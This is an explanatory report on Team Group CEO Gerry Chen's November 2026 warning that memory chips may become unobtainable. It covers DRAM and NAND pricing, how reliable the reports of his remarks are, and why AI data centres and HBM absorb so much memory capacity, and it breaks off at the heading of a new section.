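# Team Group's November 2026 warning that money may not buy memory chips

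## How are memory chips made into modules, priced and sold?

Memory chips are semiconductors that hold data in computers, phones and servers, either briefly while the device works on it or for years as storage. Since 2025 AI data centres have bought so many that other customers have begun to run short. On 2 November 2026 Chen Ching-wen (Gerry Chen), chief executive of the Taiwanese company Team Group, warned that buyers might soon be unable to get memory even at a high price. Team Group buys all its chips from other companies, mounts them on circuit boards or builds them into drives, and sells the finished products. Chen was therefore speaking as both a buyer of chips and a seller of memory.

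### The kinds of memory

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the fast working memory of a computer, phone or server. The glossary in DRAMeXchange's *FAQ* explains that a DRAM chip stores each bit in its own capacitor, which holds a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep refreshing it, and the data is lost when the power goes off. NAND flash, the storage in phones, memory cards and solid-state drives (SSDs), holds its charge without power but is much slower than DRAM, so nearly every device needs both.

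DDR5 is the current generation of ordinary DRAM for PCs and servers, and DDR4 is the previous one. A machine built for DDR4 cannot take DDR5, so the owner of an older PC, or a factory with ten-year-old controllers, has to keep buying DDR4 whatever its price. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, but the maker stacks the chips, and the stack sits beside an AI processor in the same package. HBM moves data far faster than a DDR5 module and uses more silicon per bit. Companies that design AI processors buy it, and it never passes through a firm like Team Group.

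Servers have become the largest users of both DRAM and NAND flash. The broker KGI estimated the split in November 2025, in KGI's *Surge in general server procurement fueling a memory supercycle* (2025), counting bits and not dollars:

| Use | DRAM, 2025 | DRAM, 2026 forecast | NAND flash, 2025 | NAND flash, 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 38% | 47% | 29% | 40% |
| Smartphones | 36% | 29% | 32% | 27% |
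| PCs | 10% | 8% | 21% | 17% |

KGI, a broker, made these forecasts before most of the price rise. It expected the contract price of a DDR5 chip to reach $17.20 by the end of 2026, but the 16-gigabit version already cost $48 in September, according to TechSpot's *TeamGroup warns the memory shortage has not reached its peak yet* (2026). Higher memory prices hurt phone and PC makers most, so the shift towards servers may well have been larger than KGI forecast.

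Chip makers measure capacity in gigabits, while shops use gigabytes. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so confusing the two makes a price wrong by a factor of eight. A 16-gigabit chip, the standard DDR5 size in price lists, holds 2 gigabytes, so a 32-gigabyte module needs 16 of them. Price lists often include the chip's layout, such as "2Gx8", which means roughly two billion addresses with eight bits at each. A PC module has 64 data lines, so eight of these chips work side by side, and a 32-gigabyte module carries two sets of eight. Server modules carry a few more chips for correcting errors. The research firm Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, or about $30 for a 16-gigabit chip and nearly $490 for the chips in a 32-gigabyte module.

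### From the chip plant to the customer

Three companies dominate DRAM: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. They took 37.8%, 28.7% and 20.6% of the industry's $192.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the Taipei research firm TrendForce reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Most of the remaining 13% or so belongs to the Chinese maker CXMT, whose share is 9% in the Counterpoint figures reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Nanya and Winbond, both Taiwanese, are much smaller and concentrate on older types of DRAM, which the big three are leaving behind as they move to newer production processes. The big three also lead in NAND flash, but by a smaller margin, and they compete there with Kioxia of Japan. Samsung had 29.3% of NAND revenue in the second quarter of 2026,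 according to DRAMeXchange.

A chip begins as one of many identical circuits on a silicon wafer. Once the wafer is finished, the chip maker or a contractor tests it, cuts it up and seals each working piece in a package that can go onto a circuit board. The chip makers build many modules themselves and sell them straight to the largest customers. Cloud providers, companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that run very large data centres, order finished server modules called RDIMMs. Large PC makers also buy directly from the chip makers.

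On the other path, module makers buy packaged chips, solder them to boards, test the boards and sell them under their own brand. For an SSD they add a controller, the chip that manages where data goes. Their customers are distributors, online shops, smaller computer assemblers, and factories that need memory for industrial machines. Since chips make up most of a module's cost, a module maker's profit depends heavily on when it bought them. According to TrendForce's *Tight Upstream Supply and Restocking Drive 2024 DRAM Module Revenue Growth* (2025), ADATA, another Taiwanese firm, raised its 2024 revenue by 20% with the help of cheap stock from the year before, but module makers in general struggled in the second half of 2024 to pass higher chip costs on to distributors. Some of them turned to "reball" chips, used chips from server boards with new solder on their contacts.

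TrendForce put the market for DRAM modules from such companies at $13.3 billion in 2024. The American firm Kingston had 66% of it. Team Group came fourth after its revenue grew 59%, which TrendForce credited to gaming memory, North American online sales and server memory projects. The top five together held 81%, so the four companies behind Kingston shared about 15%, and Team Group can have had no more than about 5%. It is a small customer by its suppliers' standards. TechSpot puts Team Group's total revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $311.5 million. Samsung's revenue from DRAM alone was more than 230 times that.

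Team Group is best known to gamers for its memory sticks, but business customers, including industrial ones, brought in 64% of its revenue in the first three quarters of 2026, up from roughly 24% a year earlier. The company has to find the chips to fill their orders.

### Contract price and spot price

Memory has no single market price. A contract price is what a chip maker and a regular customer agree on for a given quantity over a coming period. DRAMeXchange, the TrendForce division that tracks memory prices, says most companies fix it for two weeks to a month, though phone memory prices are usually set quarterly. It describes the typical parties to a DRAM contract as a PC maker and a DRAM manufacturer.

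The spot price is the price of chips for immediate delivery. Module makers, distributors, brokers and computer assemblers trade on the spot market, and chip makers also sell there. When supply is short, the spot price is normally higher than the contract price because spot buyers need chips that their regular deliveries did not cover. In a glut, it falls below the contract price as holders sell surplus stock at a loss.

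The spot market is much smaller than the contract market. DRAMeXchange estimates that 5–10% of DRAM output is sold there, mainly to module makers. The estimate is undated but must be some years old, since it assumes monthly output of 14 billion gigabits, whereas Counterpoint's revenue and average price for the third quarter of 2026 imply about 35 billion. But it agrees with TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019), which put the contract market at over 90% of the total, and the reasons for the imbalance have not changed. A memory plant costs billions of dollars and runs day and night, so its owner wants buyers lined up before the chips are finished. A company about to build a million laptops also wants its supply secured in advance, so the spot market gets only what is left over.

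The line between the contract and spot markets is less strict than the definitions suggest. Large module makers negotiate directly with chip makers and buy the rest of their chips through brokers and agents, yet DRAMeXchange counts their supply as part of the spot market. Team Group says it has contracts, but Chen complained that they do not bring enough chips, so the company has to buy the rest on the spot market at a premium of 30% to 50%.

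Because so little memory is traded on the spot market, spot prices can move a long way without the rest of the market following. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used to make semiconductors. Spot prices rose by 24% on average within the month, while the contract price of an 8-gigabyte DDR4 module fell by 10.5%, from $28.50 to $25.50. TrendForce said that chip makers held three to five months of unsold stock, which the spot market was far too small to absorb, and that the spot quotes reflected anxiety, with hardly any trading behind them. A jump in spot prices is therefore weak evidence of a shortage unless contract prices rise too.

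### Long-term agreements and allocation

Under ordinary contracts, buyers and sellers agree a new price every few weeks or months. A long-term agreement reserves part of a chip maker's output for one customer for a year or more, and in 2026 the usual term was much longer. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* that Samsung had signed five-year agreements with five large data centre customers by the end of July and was close to signing with five more. By October, AI companies and cloud providers were signing for three to five years, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026).

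Some of these agreements also limit the price. In the figures that Evertiq reported in December, TrendForce estimated that price ceilings covered nearly half of the volume that customers buy. Han's 70% is an upper figure for all capacity under agreement, with or without a ceiling, so the two figures are consistent. The ceilings also affect buyers outside the agreements. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) predicted in July that from the third quarter further rises in server memory prices would fall mainly on customers without an agreement, and on extra volume that customers with one bought outside it. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* adds that large buyers with long-term supply depend less on the spot market, which might make the industry's price swings milder than in the past.

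Allocation is the seller's decision on how much each customer may buy when orders exceed output. Sellers make this decision customer by customer, well before delivery. The major makers began giving customers preliminary guidance on 2027 supply in the second quarter of 2026. Price affects allocation. Early in 2026, TrendForce observed in a report carried by the trade publication I-Connect007 that cloud providers were willing to pay more to secure supply, and that other buyers had to match them to keep their allocation. But the makers also choose which products to make. They gave servers most of the capacity they added in the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). If the makers haven't produced the chips for gaming memory, a customer can't get them by offering more money.

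### Who compiles the figures

No exchange publishes memory prices as exchanges do for copper or wheat. Most figures in the press come from TrendForce, usually through DRAMeXchange. Counterpoint and TechInsights also publish market estimates, and brokers such as KGI make their own.

According to its *Price Information Center*, DRAMeXchange updates its spot prices for DRAM and NAND flash three times a day, mainly from actual transactions. For chips that seldom trade, it may also use bids and asking prices. The firm has its own trading department, so it sees deals first-hand but also takes part in the market whose prices it publishes. Even an accurate price may still reflect very few trades. In a weekly report from November 2025, TrendForce noted that sellers were holding back stock and few chips were changing hands, yet the average price of the most widely traded DDR4 chip rose 7.1% in a week.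 Loose chips then cost more per gigabit than finished modules, which put companies that turn chips into modules in a difficult position.

DRAMeXchange compiles contract prices by asking PC makers about what they paid and chip makers about what they sold, then publishes a high, a low and an average once a month. The individual prices are confidential and vary with the size of the order and the relationship between the companies. For its wider forecasts, the firm surveys the makers' output and interviews buyers, traders and distributors, according to DRAMeXchange's *Market Intelligence*. Nearly all of these people have something to gain from what the market believes about next month's price. Asking both buyers and sellers is a sensible check on that, but an outsider cannot repeat the survey.

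The contract figures also leave out special deals between sellers and a limited group of strategic customers, according to DRAMeXchange. This hardly mattered when such deals were rare. The exclusion cannot apply to every price series, because TrendForce's 2026 forecasts for server memory take long-term agreements into account. But a published contract price for PC memory may be a poor guide to what a cloud provider pays.

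Revenue and market share figures are more reliable, since Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all publish accounts. Counterpoint put their shares for the third quarter of 2026 at 38%, 29% and 21%, the same as TrendForce's after rounding.

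## What did Team Group's chief executive say on 2 November 2026?

Chen made his forecast on Team Group's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026), an article in the American business magazine Fortune, gives the fullest account in English. Chen expected the shortage to be most severe from the day of the call to the end of June 2027, and to reach the point where "even money can't buy goods". He saw "no downward price trend whatsoever" in 2027 and expected supply and demand to balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. According to *Speicherkrise* (Adam, 2026), a report on the German site EndeNews, the forecast for 2028 covered both DRAM and NAND flash.

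If the shortage is at its worst until June 2027 and can't end before July 2028, memory would be easier to get but still scarce for at least a year in between. Chip makers would have more orders than they could fill throughout that year, so prices would not have to fall.

Some of the reports go further than the words they attribute to Chen. "No downward price trend" could mean flat prices, but TechSpot says prices will climb for many more months, and Adam warns of rising prices and a worsening shortage until the second half of 2028. The summary at the top of Adam's article also extends the shortage to at least the end of 2028, though Chen's forecast would still be correct if supply caught up in August 2028.

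### "Even money can't buy goods"

The phrase is almost certainly a translation, which would explain why it sounds odd in English. Chinese speakers say 有錢也買不到貨, "even with money you can't buy the goods", when something is so scarce that even people willing to pay for it can't get it. The last character, 貨, means stock or merchandise, which to a module maker most likely means chips, though TechSpot took Chen to be talking about chip-based products in general. A module maker can't build anything without chips, but a shopper may still find a laptop made with chips the manufacturer bought months earlier.

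The reports also differ on how certain Chen was and how many buyers he had in mind. According to TechSpot, he said people will soon be unable to buy anything, however much money they have. Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* says that this "could" happen, and only to "some purchasers". Niederste-Berg's *TeamGroup-CEO zur Speicherkrise*, on the German site Hardwareluxx, also presents it as a possibility, for 2027, and has "vielleicht" (perhaps) in the headline.

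The weaker version of Chen's warning is much easier to believe. Chip plants will keep running through the shortage, and cloud providers have already reserved a large part of their output for years ahead. Chen must have meant that chips would run out for buyers further back in the queue, such as Team Group.

### Where the quotations come from

Herbst credits the forecast to a report that BigGo Finance, a financial news site, published on the day of the call. Tom's Hardware credits BigGo for the phrases about money and prices, and TechSpot links to the same report. The three publications repeat BigGo faithfully, but because they all rely on it, their agreement doesn't confirm that BigGo heard Chen correctly.

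Neither Herbst nor TechSpot says whether BigGo based its report on a recording, a transcript or someone's notes, and neither cites slides from Team Group. BigGo filed the report under only Team Group's stock code and the date, which suggests it is part of a standard series on company results. If software transcribed or translated the call, it could have introduced a mistake that every later article would repeat. The English quotations are best read as a close paraphrase without a recording or Chinese transcript to check them against.

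Han (2026), *Team Group expands capacity 50% for AI and industrial control*, is the one account that probably doesn't depend on BigGo. Han reported from Taipei for the trade newspaper DigiTimes and quoted Team Group's chairman, Dann-Ning Hsia, who does not appear in the BigGo material that Herbst and TechSpot used. Han attributes the forecast of the worst period to Team Group as a company, so the forecast was probably management's view and not Chen's alone.

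BigGo remains the only identified source for the phrase about money, the price forecast and the 2028 date, but they fit what Team Group had been telling reporters for months. At the start of August the company expected the DRAM shortage to last through 2027, according to *Team Group 2Q26 profit surges more than 200-fold* (Han, 2026). On 11 September Chen said that prices were still rising and would go on rising, and that "this time is really different", according to *記憶體漲價趨勢不會停 十銓：這次真的不一樣* (林, 2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times. A shortage lasting through 2027 could, however, have ended in January 2028, so by November the company had pushed the earliest possible end back by about half a year.

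Taiwanese coverage gives Chen other titles. 林 calls him 總經理, or general manager, and DIGITIMES called him president in May 2024. In a Taiwanese company, the 總經理 usually runs the business day to day under the chairman, and English-language writers translate the title as general manager, president or chief executive.

Fortune's headline is more misleading, because it calls Chen a "memory chip CEO" and Team Group makes no chips. Chen knows how many chips his suppliers offer him and at what price, so he is a good source on how the shortage affects a smaller buyer. But he relies on what suppliers tell him and on published forecasts to judge how much Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron will produce in 2028.

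The latest date in the coverage, 2029, has the weakest support. According to 金融界's *十铨科技CEO陈庆文预计内存芯片短缺2026年底起恶化至2027年底* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, Chen expected supply and demand to balance in the second half of 2028 or even later. The same sentence adds that affordable memory might become easier to get only in 2029, while high-end chips would stay scarce. TechSpot's account doesn't mention 2029, and Herbst's account of the forecast stops at 2028. According to a note at the foot of the Chinese article, AI generated it from third-party data. The article mixes Chen's remarks with comments from a Chinese storage company and a broker's research, so the 2029 date may not be his. It also confuses gigabits with gigabytes when it gives the price of a DDR5 chip.

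The idea is reasonable, since prices could take some months to fall after supply catches up. But the evidence is too weak to attribute it to Chen.

### Does the worst period end in mid-2027 or at the end of the year?

Tom's Hardware reported that Chen expected the shortage to get worse from the end of 2026 until the end of 2027. Han, TechSpot and Herbst all put the end of the worst period six months earlier, in mid-2027. Both timelines can't be right. A phone maker planning its production for Christmas 2027 could hope for better supply by the time it placed its orders if the worst ended in mid-2027, but it would be buying in the worst months if the shortage kept growing until the end of the year.

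| Account | Published in November 2026 | Worst period | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han | 4th | Fourth quarter of 2026 to second quarter of 2027 | Own reporting in Taipei |
| TechSpot | 4th | Fourth quarter of 2026 to end of second quarter of 2027 | BigGo |
| Tom's Hardware | 4th | Worsening from end of 2026 to end of 2027 | BigGo |
| 金融界 | 5th | Worsening from end of 2026 to end of 2027 | Probably Tom's Hardware |
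| Herbst | 10th | 2 November 2026 to end of second quarter of 2027 | BigGo |

The earlier date is almost certainly right. Herbst and TechSpot took it from the same BigGo report that Tom's Hardware used, and Han's separate account gives the same date. The Chinese article with the later date probably repeats the mistake in Tom's Hardware, because it came out a day after that article and has the same unusual dates and the same phrase, "some purchasers could".

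The slip is easy to make, because dropping four words from "the end of the second quarter of 2027" leaves "the end of 2027". The later date would also have looked familiar, since Team Group had spoken in August of a shortage through 2027. In 三立新聞網's *記憶體每股配8.6元的它 8月17日除息*, an August article about Team Group's dividend, TrendForce also said the gap between supply and demand might last until the end of 2027, and expected the most severe shortage in the first half of that year.

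Chen's prediction that the worst period would be the first half of 2027 was not new. TrendForce had published a similar forecast in August, with the worst period starting one quarter later and ending at the same time. Chen may have based his dates on his own dealings with suppliers, or he may have been repeating TrendForce's forecast.

### What had already happened by 2 November

Chen told investors that Team Group's contracts were bringing in too few chips and that it was buying more on the spot market at a premium. The contract price of a common DDR5 chip had risen more than fivefold in a year, Chen said, and AI servers and other business uses were taking most of the world's DRAM. Chen attributed Team Group's turn towards business customers to this demand rather than a change of strategy. TechSpot also reports that the company has been signing long-term supply agreements with chip makers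 for around 30 years, and that Chen no longer saw anything "traditional" in the market.

"We have contracts but can't get enough volume," Chen said. Herbst puts this under a heading that contracts no longer guarantee supply, but Chen did not accuse any chip maker of breaking one. A supplier could deliver every chip it had promised and still leave Team Group short if the company ordered more than its agreements covered.

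According to TechSpot, buyers could still get memory in early November by paying extra, but Chen predicted that soon even this would not be enough. He dated the start of the worst period to the fourth quarter, which began on 1 October, so by then it was already a month old. If he was right, paying extra should stop working sometime between November 2026 and June 2027, so a buyer who found chips in early December 2026 would not have proved him wrong.

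### The predictions as four testable claims

Chen did not quantify how severe the shortage would be, name the buyers who would go without, or specify which prices he meant. His predictions need to be somewhat more specific before anyone can check them.

1. The shortage is at its worst between October 2026 and June 2027. To test this, one has to compare how much of their orders buyers receive in those nine months with what they receive before and afterwards. The price level is a poor substitute, because prices can go on rising after supply has started to improve. Figures from late 2026 can show that the shortage is getting worse, but only those from the second half of 2027 can show that it has passed its peak.

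2. By June 2027, some buyers who are willing to pay the going price or more can't get the memory they need. High prices are not enough to confirm this, and neither is a buyer who gives up because the price is too high. There have to be customers whom sellers turn away, or who receive only part of an order after offering to pay for all of it. Since Chen spoke of what could happen, a few such cases would bear him out only weakly, and many would do so strongly.

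3. Memory does not get cheaper in 2027. Contract prices are the better test, since they cover most of the trade. Contract prices that level off would be consistent with the claim, while a fall lasting two quarters would refute it. The prices Chen cited on the call were for DRAM, so a fall in NAND flash alone would be a less clear failure.

4. Supply and demand do not balance before July 2028. Balance here means that chip makers can fill their orders at the going price without rationing customers. The claim has no upper limit, so a shortage that lasted until 2030 would not contradict it, and Chen can be wrong only if supply catches up sooner than he expects. Because he included both DRAM and NAND flash, he would be partly wrong if one of them recovered early. Until 2028, the claim can only be set against chip makers' building plans and other people's forecasts.

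## Why does AI take so much of the world's memory?

The demand Chen described is for several kinds of memory at once. An AI data centre needs HBM next to its AI processors, ordinary DRAM for the rest of each server, and SSDs to store data. HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same plants, so in the short run a maker that wants more of one has to make less of the other.

### Why AI processors need HBM

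A large language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each new token the processor has to read weights from memory. It also reads the stored context of the conversation, the intermediate results for everything the user and the model have written so far. The processor can read the weights once and use them for many users at the same time, but every conversation has its own context, so longer conversations and more users both increase the memory a data centre needs.

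Ordinary DRAM is too slow for large AI processors. A DDR5 module delivers about 50 to 100 gigabytes a second, while a stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, delivers more than 2,000, according to Naji's *Total Recall*, a report from the investment bank William Blair. Micron's HBM4 stacks for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform hold 36 gigabytes each and deliver over 2,800 gigabytes a second, according to Borecraft's *Micron is selling every tier of AI memory at once*. A large AI processor usually has eight stacks. Eight of Micron's hold 288 gigabytes, and the processor can read all of it about 78 times a second. Eight fast DDR5 modules would take more than a third of a second to deliver the same amount once.

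At the Hot Chips conference in August, Micron said that AI processors' computing speed grows roughly threefold every two years, while the bandwidth of memory such as HBM less than doubles (ServeTheHome, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). The memory close to a processor is also roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than large models need, one researcher told Scientific American. To fit these models, developers spread each one over many processors, each with its own HBM.

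The amount of memory per processor is also rising. In June, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) put the memory on custom AI processors, such as those Google designs, at 216 or 288 gigabytes in 2026, up from 96 or 192. Nvidia's Rubin has about as much memory as its predecessor, but TrendForce expected Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, to carry 384 gigabytes in 2027.

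### How much ordinary memory HBM displaces

Micron's executive vice president Sumit Sadana said in August that making 100 bits of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, means giving up about 300 bits of ordinary DDR memory, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). Sadana expected the ratio to reach nearly four to one with HBM4E, the generation after HBM4.

HBM uses part of its extra silicon to move data faster. An HBM4 stack has about 2,000 data lines, compared with 64 in a PC module, and every chip in the stack needs room for the vertical connections that carry the data. Stacking also adds manufacturing steps, and a fault in one chip can spoil the others. According to Micron, the memory silicon around a processor with eight HBM4 stacks can cover more than eight times the processor's area.

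Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 such processors with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, or about 20.7 terabytes in total. At the three-to-one ratio, the same silicon would have made 62 terabytes of DDR5, enough for more than 1,900 PCs with 32 gigabytes each.

TrendForce estimated that HBM would take 22% of the industry's DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 and 30% a year later. To see how this affects other buyers, suppose chip makers process 100 wafers, each of which can yield three units of ordinary DRAM or one unit of HBM.

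| Wafers used for HBM, out of 100 | HBM produced | Ordinary DRAM produced | All DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 22 (end of 2026) | 22 | 234 | 256 |
| 30 (end of 2027) | 30 | 210 | 240 |

The eight wafers that move to HBM during 2027 add 8 units of HBM and remove 24 units of ordinary DRAM, a loss of about 10%. To keep ordinary output level, the makers would have to get about 11% more memory out of their plants, by processing more wafers or fitting more bits on each one. They do both in most years, so HBM's growing share doesn't have to reduce the supply of ordinary DRAM, but it uses up much of the growth that would otherwise go to other buyers.

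The example gives HBM 8.6% of all bits at the end of 2026 and 12.5% a year later. TrendForce's own estimates are 9% and 13%, so Micron's ratio seems about right for the industry, even though Micron sells HBM. At a four-to-one ratio, the same amount of HBM would need a third more wafers.

The shift towards HBM explains the memory shortage less well in late 2026 than it did in 2025, though press coverage often gives it as the only cause. Herbst, for example, attributes the lack of memory for consumer devices to the big three's shift towards HBM. HBM prices are set a year at a time, and while they were fixed, the price of ordinary server memory soared. TrendForce estimates that a wafer of 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules has brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter of 2026.

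The gap has probably widened since. The DDR5 chip that cost $48 in September works out to $3 per gigabit, and a wafer yields about three times as many gigabits of DDR5 as of HBM, so HBM would have to sell for around $9 per gigabit to bring in as much per wafer. In late October, a Counterpoint analyst said HBM4 was heading towards $4 per gigabit, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. A chip maker thinking only of this year's revenue would have moved wafers back to DDR5. TrendForce expected the makers to use the option of switching back to DDR5 to demand much higher HBM prices for 2027.

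### Servers also need ordinary memory and storage

An AI processor works alongside ordinary processors (CPUs), which prepare its data and run the rest of the software. Futurum's *Can Micron’s Modular Memory Upgrade Help NVIDIA’s CPUs Outperform?* describes three tiers of memory in an AI data centre. HBM serves the AI processors, low-power DRAM serves the CPUs that work most closely with them, and DDR5 modules serve general-purpose servers. Phones also use low-power DRAM, so data centres compete directly with phone makers for it. One of Micron's low-power server modules holds 256 gigabytes, about as much as 20 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

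The number of CPUs per AI processor is also rising. AI servers traditionally had one CPU for every eight AI processors, according to DRAMeXchange, but newer designs are moving towards one for every four, and the NVL72 has one for every two. AI agents also add to demand because they carry out tasks in many steps, such as running programs and searching files, and much of that work runs on CPUs with ordinary DRAM. Counterpoint attributes an unprecedented demand for conventional DRAM to agents. In the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from other DRAM grew faster.

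In its report of 17 November 2025, KGI called AI the main cause of the price rise, but said that orders for general servers had amplified it. It expected the large American cloud providers to buy 50% more general servers in 2026 and gave three reasons. These companies had been keeping servers longer since 2022, so many old machines were due for replacement. Spending on AI had also cut into their budgets for general servers for two years. And they were ordering some of their 2027 servers early because they expected a shortage.

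The last reason matters for judging the shortage because buyers who order early for fear of running short make the shortage worse now but reduce demand later. KGI did not estimate how much of the increase came from early ordering.

KGI's *Server demand to strengthen; PC & smartphone demand to weaken in 2026F* (2025), published three days later, covered the whole world and was more restrained. It forecast that general server shipments would grow by only 10% in 2026, because the strong orders came mainly from Microsoft and Amazon while traditional server brands such as Dell were losing ground. It expected shipments of AI servers to grow by 70–80%, and of all servers by 16%. Since KGI also expected servers to use 45% more DRAM in 2026, the average server would need about 25% more memory than the year before, which would add more to demand than the growth in the number of servers.

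By the third quarter of 2026, ordinary server memory was driving the memory market. North American cloud providers had signed long-term agreements and then ordered additional server modules. TrendForce named these extra orders as the main reason contract prices rose that quarter, Evertiq reported in December.

Data centres use NAND flash to store training data, saved copies of models and, increasingly, conversation contexts that don't fit in DRAM. KGI forecast in November 2025 that server SSD volume would grow 62% in 2026. Micron (2026) told investors in June that its quarterly revenue from data centre SSDs had passed $5 billion, more than double the previous quarter's. No SSD factory doubles its output in three months, so most of that increase must have come from higher prices or from drives that Micron would otherwise have sold to someone else.

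### Memory's share of cloud providers' spending

DRAM and NAND flash together will take 47% of the large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), published on 25 August. Capital spending is what a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly servers and the buildings that house them. The estimate apparently includes the HBM inside AI processors, which cloud providers pay for as part of the processor.

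TrendForce also expected total capital spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027. Setting the 2025 total at 100 shows what its percentages imply:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Most of the increase in 2026 comes from higher prices. TrendForce expected the contract price of server DRAM to rise by about 270% over the year, to 3.7 times its level at the end of 2025, and that of server SSDs by 235%. But a yearly budget depends on the average price over the year. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) gives TrendForce's quarterly price rises for server DDR5 as 93–98%, 53–58%, 13–18% and 3–8%. The midpoints of these ranges give an average 2026 price about three times the price at the end of 2025. Volume grew much less, if KGI's forecast of 45% more server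 DRAM was roughly right. The price of HBM4, however, didn't change from the first quarter to the last, so cloud providers' HBM bill grew mainly because they bought more.

The same is true of the whole DRAM market. TechRadar compares a 369% rise in revenue with a 4% rise in shipments, but the revenue figure covers a year and the shipments figure covers a single quarter. TrendForce reports that industry revenue grew by 24.5% in that quarter, so with 4% more memory sold, the average price must have risen by about 20%.

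Cloud providers accept high memory prices because memory is only one part of a data centre that would stand idle without it. KGI expected sellers to pass higher memory costs on to server customers with little effect on demand, but not to buyers of PCs and phones. If cloud providers hardly cut their orders as prices rise, prices have to climb until other buyers cut theirs enough for demand to match supply. In KGI's model, supply would still cover about 90% of demand at the tightest point.

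TrendForce's figures imply that cloud providers will spend 117% more on memory in 2027 than in 2026. TrendForce expected the supply of HBM and server DRAM to grow by only 27%, through better production processes and new factories in the second half of the year. If the volume cloud providers buy grows at the same rate, the average price they pay has to rise by about 71%. At 2026 prices, that larger volume would take only about 40% of their 2027 budget, so the whole increase in memory's share of the budget, from 47% to 68%, comes from higher prices.

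Some of that price rise is already nearly certain. If server DDR5 stayed at its forecast price for the end of 2026, its average price in 2027 would be about 21% higher than in 2026. TrendForce also expected HBM prices to rise by 70–140%. But HBM is a small part of the memory that servers use, so an average rise of 71% would probably require server DRAM prices to keep rising too, and price ceilings in some long-term agreements make that less likely.

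The 68% share is also hard to believe because cloud providers would have to spend 9% less on everything other than memory in a year when their budgets grew by half. They could hardly do that while installing many more AI processors. TrendForce itself suggested that they might raise their budgets further or put less memory in each system, either of which would lower the share.

TrendForce's forecast for the whole market supports the same conclusion. In May it expected DRAM revenue to grow by 46% in 2027, from $618.7 billion to $903.3 billion. If cloud providers bought half of all memory in 2026, and their bill rose by 117% while the whole market grew by 46%, everyone else would have to spend about a quarter less. TrendForce may have raised its forecast by August, but Gartner (2026), an American research firm, was still cautious that month. It put memory revenue at $837 billion in 2026 and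 expected the entire chip industry's revenue, including memory, to grow by only about $300 billion in 2027.

The estimate for 2026 is more solid, though another estimate is much lower. The research firm SemiAnalysis put memory at about 30% of large cloud providers' capital spending in 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024, according to Digital Today. SemiAnalysis had assumed that DRAM prices would more than double in 2026, whereas TrendForce expected server DRAM to reach 3.7 times its earlier price. Applying TrendForce's price increase would raise SemiAnalysis's estimate to as much as 44%, so the two firms may disagree mostly about prices. Both estimates imply a large change in the cost of building a data centre.

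### Do data centres take most of the world's DRAM?

The best current estimate, from TrendForce's August report, is that HBM and server modules together will make up 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026. The true share for data centres is probably a few points higher, because the estimate appears to leave out the low-power DRAM in AI servers.

Counting wafers gives a larger share, because HBM takes more wafers per bit than other DRAM. If HBM makes up 9% of bits, server modules make up the other 42 points. If HBM uses 22% of wafers, and a wafer yields as many bits for servers as for PCs and phones, server modules need about 36% of wafers. Data centres and other servers would then use about 58% of the industry's DRAM capacity. This number is more useful to a buyer who can't get chips, because those wafers could have made the memory the buyer wanted.

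Chen's statement that AI servers and other business uses take most of the world's DRAM is therefore correct for 2026, by a small margin measured in bits and a comfortable one measured in wafers. Their share will probably grow. Servers will account for more than 60% of DRAM demand in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026), which drew on a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. If servers had 51% in 2026 and get 27% more memory in 2027, as TrendForce expected, a 60% share would leave about 12% less memory for everyone else than in 2026. The drop would be smaller if Nikkei's figure includes the low-power server DRAM that TrendForce's leaves out.

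Chen spoke of AI servers and enterprise applications together, but according to a heading in Herbst's article, AI servers alone absorb most of the world's memory. That would be true in bits only if AI servers took nearly every server module as well as all the HBM. KGI's growth rates imply that only about one in seven servers shipped in 2026 would be an AI server. AI servers hold far more memory than other servers, but the others still need some. The heading also covers NAND flash, and KGI expected servers of all kinds to take only 40% of that in 2026.

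Nobody has published a reliable figure for AI's share of the world's memory. That share is becoming harder to define because a cloud provider can use the same general-purpose server for a shop's website one day and for AI agents the next.

AI can take little more memory from PCs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers, though he later complained that the remark had been taken out of context. KGI forecast that PCs would take only 8% of DRAM in 2026. If PC makers had bought none that year, servers could have had about a sixth more.

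## How can a buyer with money fail to get memory?

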